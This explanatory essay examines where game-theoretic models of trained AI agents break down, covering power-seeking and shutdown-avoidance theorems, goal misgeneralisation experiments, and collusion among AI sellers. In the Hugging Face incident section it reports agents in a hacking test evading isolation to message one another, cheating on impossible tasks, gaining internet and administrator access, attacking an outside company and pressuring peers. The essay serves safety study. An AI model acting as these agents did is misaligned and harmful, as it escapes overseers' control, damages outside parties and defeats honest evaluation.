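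Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues bears more directly on power-seeking. Agents in a maze earned a reward for each chest they opened, and opening one used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test the ratio was reversed, but the agents still routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed their reward.

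Training can make an agent want resources for their own sake. If the modeller leaves this desire out of the payoffs, the model will underestimate how much the agent accumulates. For example, a model in which the agent values only chests predicts that it will stop collecting keys once it has enough, but an agent that also wants keys may keep collecting them.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) cites an argument by Turner that trained agents don't necessarily want reward. Training adjusts the network so that actions followed by reward become more likely. This also affects what the network does in situations that didn't occur in training, but the network doesn't have to represent reward or aim at it. The argument applies especially to methods that adjust action probabilities directly, as Luo, Fu and colleagues did. It is weaker for the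 Q-learning sellers, whose tables consist of estimates of future reward.

The retrained model shows the difference, because its agents never saw the training reward. In one example, the original agent loosened the rule in response to a rejection marked as wrong, whereas the retrained agent planned to ask for the log in pieces.

A learned agent may not even have a single goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with one component that chose actions and another that predicted reward, and in CoinRun the two components learned different substitutes for the coin.

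The points overstate how often the retrained agents collude, but they understate collusion among Cahyono's agents, many of which kept colluding after it had stopped benefiting them.

### The agent is optimal

Turner and colleagues proved their theorems about power for optimal agents and left trained agents to later work. Turner and Tadepalli show that optimality isn't necessary and that the results depend on whether we can redirect the agent by changing its settings, a property they call retargetability.

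Their simplest example is Pac-Man with three outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. We can assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in six ways. An agent that always picks the best outcome dies in the two cases where death is worth 10 and survives in the other four.

Suppose the agent picks the best outcome only 60 per cent of the time, and each of the other two 20 per cent of the time. In the two cases where death is worth 10, it dies 60 per cent of the time. In the other four, it survives 80 per cent of the time, so survival is still the more likely result in most cases. Even an agent that always picked the worst outcome would survive in four of the six cases.

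The general theorem compares two sets of outcomes, such as dying and surviving. It has three conditions:

- For every setting that makes the agent favour the first set, there are n rearrangements that make it favour the second.
- The rearranged settings are ones that the agent could really have.
- No two of these rearrangements produce the same setting.

At least n times as many settings then favour the second set as favour the first. In Pac-Man, n is 2.

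An agent doesn't meet these conditions if it dies whatever its settings are, or if it is too weak to do anything other than what it already does. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, an older learning method called DQN explored so poorly that it never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could send it elsewhere. An agent that explores better is easier to redirect. If it stays in the first room because a key there is worth more than a sword in another room, swapping their values makes it leave.

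Models that assume optimal behaviour overstate power-seeking by weak agents, but the error should shrink as agents become more capable. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli wrote that training an agent was not yet dangerous, because agents could not learn the complex sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes. This is much less reassuring now that agents have broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems.

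It is less clear whether language models meet the theorem's conditions. A model that follows instructions is easy to redirect between tasks, but a developer can also train it to accept shutdown regardless of its task. If this training works, rearranging the tasks won't change how the model responds to shutdown, and the theorem doesn't apply to that choice. We can't use the theorem to predict whether the training will work. Turner and Tadepalli also don't yet see how to apply it to environments with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe, and much real work fits this description.

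### The goal is a random draw

Developers choose rewards carefully, so a random draw from all possible goals is a poor model of a trained agent's goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore considers only the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in training were optimal. In CoinRun, this set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

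Suppose a trained agent meets a new situation in which it can either shut down or carry on.

1. Shutting down brings a reward of 5 once. If the agent carries on, it can settle in a state worth 1 per round. With a discount factor of 0.75, this is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4, so the agent shuts down.
2. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down brings 1 and carrying on is worth 5 ÷ 0.25 = 20, so the agent carries on.
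3. Neither state occurred in training, so both reward functions fit the training equally well.

If there are n states in which the agent could settle like this, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on. So at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90 per cent when there are nine such states.

Krakovna and Kramar present this result under simplifying assumptions. The agent must learn a goal, and every goal compatible with its training must be equally likely. The numbers of states and actions must be finite, the discount factor must be high, and no reward can be negative. The agent must also be unable to return from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

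The assumption about rewards matters because some agents may get negative rewards for carrying on. Suppose an agent gets −1 once for shutting down, and −2 in each of four rounds for carrying on, or −8 in total. If the two rewards are swapped, the agent gets −2 for shutting down and −4 in total for carrying on, so it still prefers to shut down and the proof no longer works.

Current training probably doesn't meet the last condition either. Deployed agents keep encountering familiar tools and requests, even when part of the situation is new. A developer can also include shutdowns in training, which holds fixed some of the rewards that have to be swapped in the proof.

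Langosco and colleagues found evidence against the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. They trained agents to reach a yellow line, then made them choose between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. In this experiment and the others, repeated training runs with different random starting points produced similar behaviour. If training picked a compatible goal at random, some runs should have produced agents that favoured shape and others agents that favoured colour. The researchers expect training to favour substitute goals that are simpler or that earn reward more often.

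The learned goal may not even belong to the compatible set. In another maze, agents learned to go to the upper right corner, where the cheese always was. When the researchers trained agents with the cheese spread over a region near the corner, the agents still used the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, although this was no longer the best way to find the cheese.

So the theorem could overstate or understate how often trained agents avoid shutdown, depending on which goals training favours. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could favour harmful goals. A highly capable system with such goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high rewards, which would reinforce its harmful goals. This argument concerns future systems and assumes that they have already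 acquired harmful goals.

### Play reaches an equilibrium

Learning doesn't have to end in an equilibrium, even in a very simple game. In matching pennies, player A wants the two coins to match and player B wants them to differ. If both players always choose the side that would have won the previous round, they cycle through all four combinations of heads and tails and never settle on one.

| Round | A shows | B shows | Winner |
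|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | A |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | B |
| 3 | Tails | Tails | A |
| 4 | Tails | Heads | B |
| 5 | Heads | Heads | A |

The players repeat this cycle forever. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, but they never reach it because each adapts to a choice that the other is about to change. Similarly, replicator dynamics sometimes produced cycles in the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, and Lee's markets with four GPT sellers never settled.

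When play doesn't settle into an equilibrium, a model that assumes one can overstate how stable collusion will be. Customers can still be harmed, because prices can drift above the competitive level without an equilibrium to keep them there.

A different error arises in games with many equilibria, where the model does not predict which one the agents will reach. Agents with similar training may share habits that lead them to the same one. Suppose two agents must each pick one of ten equally good meeting places without talking. If both choose at random, they meet 10 per cent of the time. If both have learned to favour the same place and each chooses it 80 per cent of the time, they meet about 64 per cent of the time.

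In Lee's study, sellers run by Gemini and Claude habitually opened with high prices, which tended to last. Shared habits can keep prices high even if the agents don't know that they are related, so this mechanism differs from the partial transparency that Duclaux and colleagues study. Models from different companies may also share some habits, because they learn from much of the same text.

Treating agents that have learned the same habits as strangers will usually understate how easily they coordinate. Whether they collude depends on which habits they share, since agents that all tend to undercut one another would keep prices low.

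### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of unplanned coordination between AI agents took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records for the investigation.

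The test's creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs were impossible to break into in the permitted way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Along the way, agents gained internet access and administrator rights on an internal system.

This fits the theory of instrumental goals quite well. Tarsney's results suggest that an agent will take greater risks to gain power if it can achieve little without power, and an agent with an impossible task can achieve nothing within the rules. The agents also had a reason to want general means of cheating, because these would help with many tasks. OpenAI's technical report on the incident adds that persistence is valuable in an agent but can amplify misalignment.

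However, a payoff table based on the real scoring rule would not have predicted the attack, because the agents were responding to a rule they had imagined. They had already worked out how to produce the answers and could have got full marks by submitting them. They held back because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, but OpenAI did not use such a scorer.

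The payoffs also don't explain why some agents gave up their own chances to help the others. Some ran experiments likely to make them fail their tasks, and several crashed or ended their own runs while sharing information about how to cheat.

Suppose such an experiment would reduce an agent's chance of passing from 5 per cent to zero, but raise the chance of each of 700 others by one percentage point. An agent that cares only about its own score would lose 0.05 expected passes and gain nothing, whereas a player that cares about all the agents' scores would lose 0.05 and gain 7. The figures are invented, but the same contrast arises whenever one agent's loss is small and many others benefit.

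Duclaux and colleagues call this behaviour apparently irrational for the individual agent, and the word "apparently" matters because some of the agents had little or nothing to lose. Recruiting agents looked for others that had nearly used up their budgets, and one told its target that the target had no score left to protect. An agent with no chance of passing loses nothing by helping, but its own payoff still gives it no reason to help.

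Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers", even though they realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Training may explain this behaviour, as an OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had in some cases included collaborating with other agents. The investigators could not check this explanation because the behaviour's origins in training were outside the scope of their work.

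The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the records. They warn that its summaries may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

### What counts as one player?

A player in game theory is anything that has its own payoffs and makes its own choices. The number of players is usually obvious when they are people or firms, but for copies of a model it depends on what we count. The 1,200 agents in the attack had separate tasks and scores. But about 95 per cent of them were copies of a single internal research model and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so almost all of them ran on one of two sets of parameters. They also pooled much of what they knew on the message board.

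Copies of an agent make similar choices because they share parameters. Suppose an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy believes that the copy will make the same choice with probability s.

1. If it cooperates, it can expect 3s.
2. If it defects, it can expect 5(1 − s) + s = 5 − 4s.
3. Cooperation looks better if 3s > 5 − 4s, which means s > 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

An agent that follows causal decision theory would still defect. But if two deterministic copies receive identical instructions, they will make the same choice whichever theory they follow, so the two outcomes in which one exploits the other cannot occur. Copies with different tasks and histories are less alike, so s will be lower.

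Training can also merge the agents' payoffs. In the experiment by Luo, Fu and colleagues, the two agents had separate roles and memories in the game but shared the same parameters, and training rewarded each message according to the average result of both agents' verdicts.

Shared memory can make separate agents act even more like one. During the incident, an agent with a small budget passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent took over the research and then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

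Deleting copies' messages may not erase everything they share. OpenAI reports that the agents behind the July message board had been in training while an earlier, similar board existed. The company had erased an earlier board's messages two days before the new one appeared. The agents may have learned in training that other agents would be there to answer. They could also have invented the board independently, as other agents had in May.

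Treating all 1,200 agents as one player would still be wrong, because they behaved more like separate players who cared to some extent about one another's success. Recruiters pressured others to run risky experiments, and a single player has no need to pressure itself. The agents also had conflicts, and began signing their messages cryptographically after some impersonated others.

A model that treats copies of an agent as entirely separate and selfish will understate collusion, especially when it requires sacrifice, while a model that treats them as one player will overstate how well they coordinate. The first error matters most when safety depends on the number of agents, because ten copies that check one another's work may provide little more protection than one.

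### Signs that an assumption has failed

What agents write won't always show which assumption has failed. In one environment that Rose and colleagues examined, agents wrote about their coordination in only two of 229 collusive episodes. The tests in the table therefore rely mainly on how agents act when conditions change.

| Assumption | How it fails | Direction of error | Observation that would reveal it |
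|---|---|---|---|
| The agent maximises the stated payoff | Training produces another goal or a habit, or the agent imagines a different scoring rule | Either; understates power-seeking if the agent comes to value resources for themselves | Its behaviour stays the same after the payoffs change, or it keeps collecting resources it can't use |
| The agent is optimal | The agent is too weak to find or carry out the best plan | Overstates power-seeking, but less so for more capable agents | More capable versions gain more access or resources on the same task |
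| The goal is a random draw | Training favours some goals over others that fit equally well | Unknown until we know which goals it favours | Repeated training runs lead to the same choice in a new situation |
| Play reaches an equilibrium | Agents go on adapting to each other, or stop learning too early | Overstates the stability of collusion, though prices may stay high | Behaviour keeps changing, or one agent could earn more by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs |
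| Players have no shared habits that favour one equilibrium | Similar training leads agents to the same choice | Usually understates coordination | Copies coordinate more often than unrelated models do, without communicating |
| The players are separate | Copies share parameters, memory or concern for one another's success | Understates collusion, especially when it requires sacrifice | An agent gives up some of its own score to help a copy, even though it can't expect anything in return |
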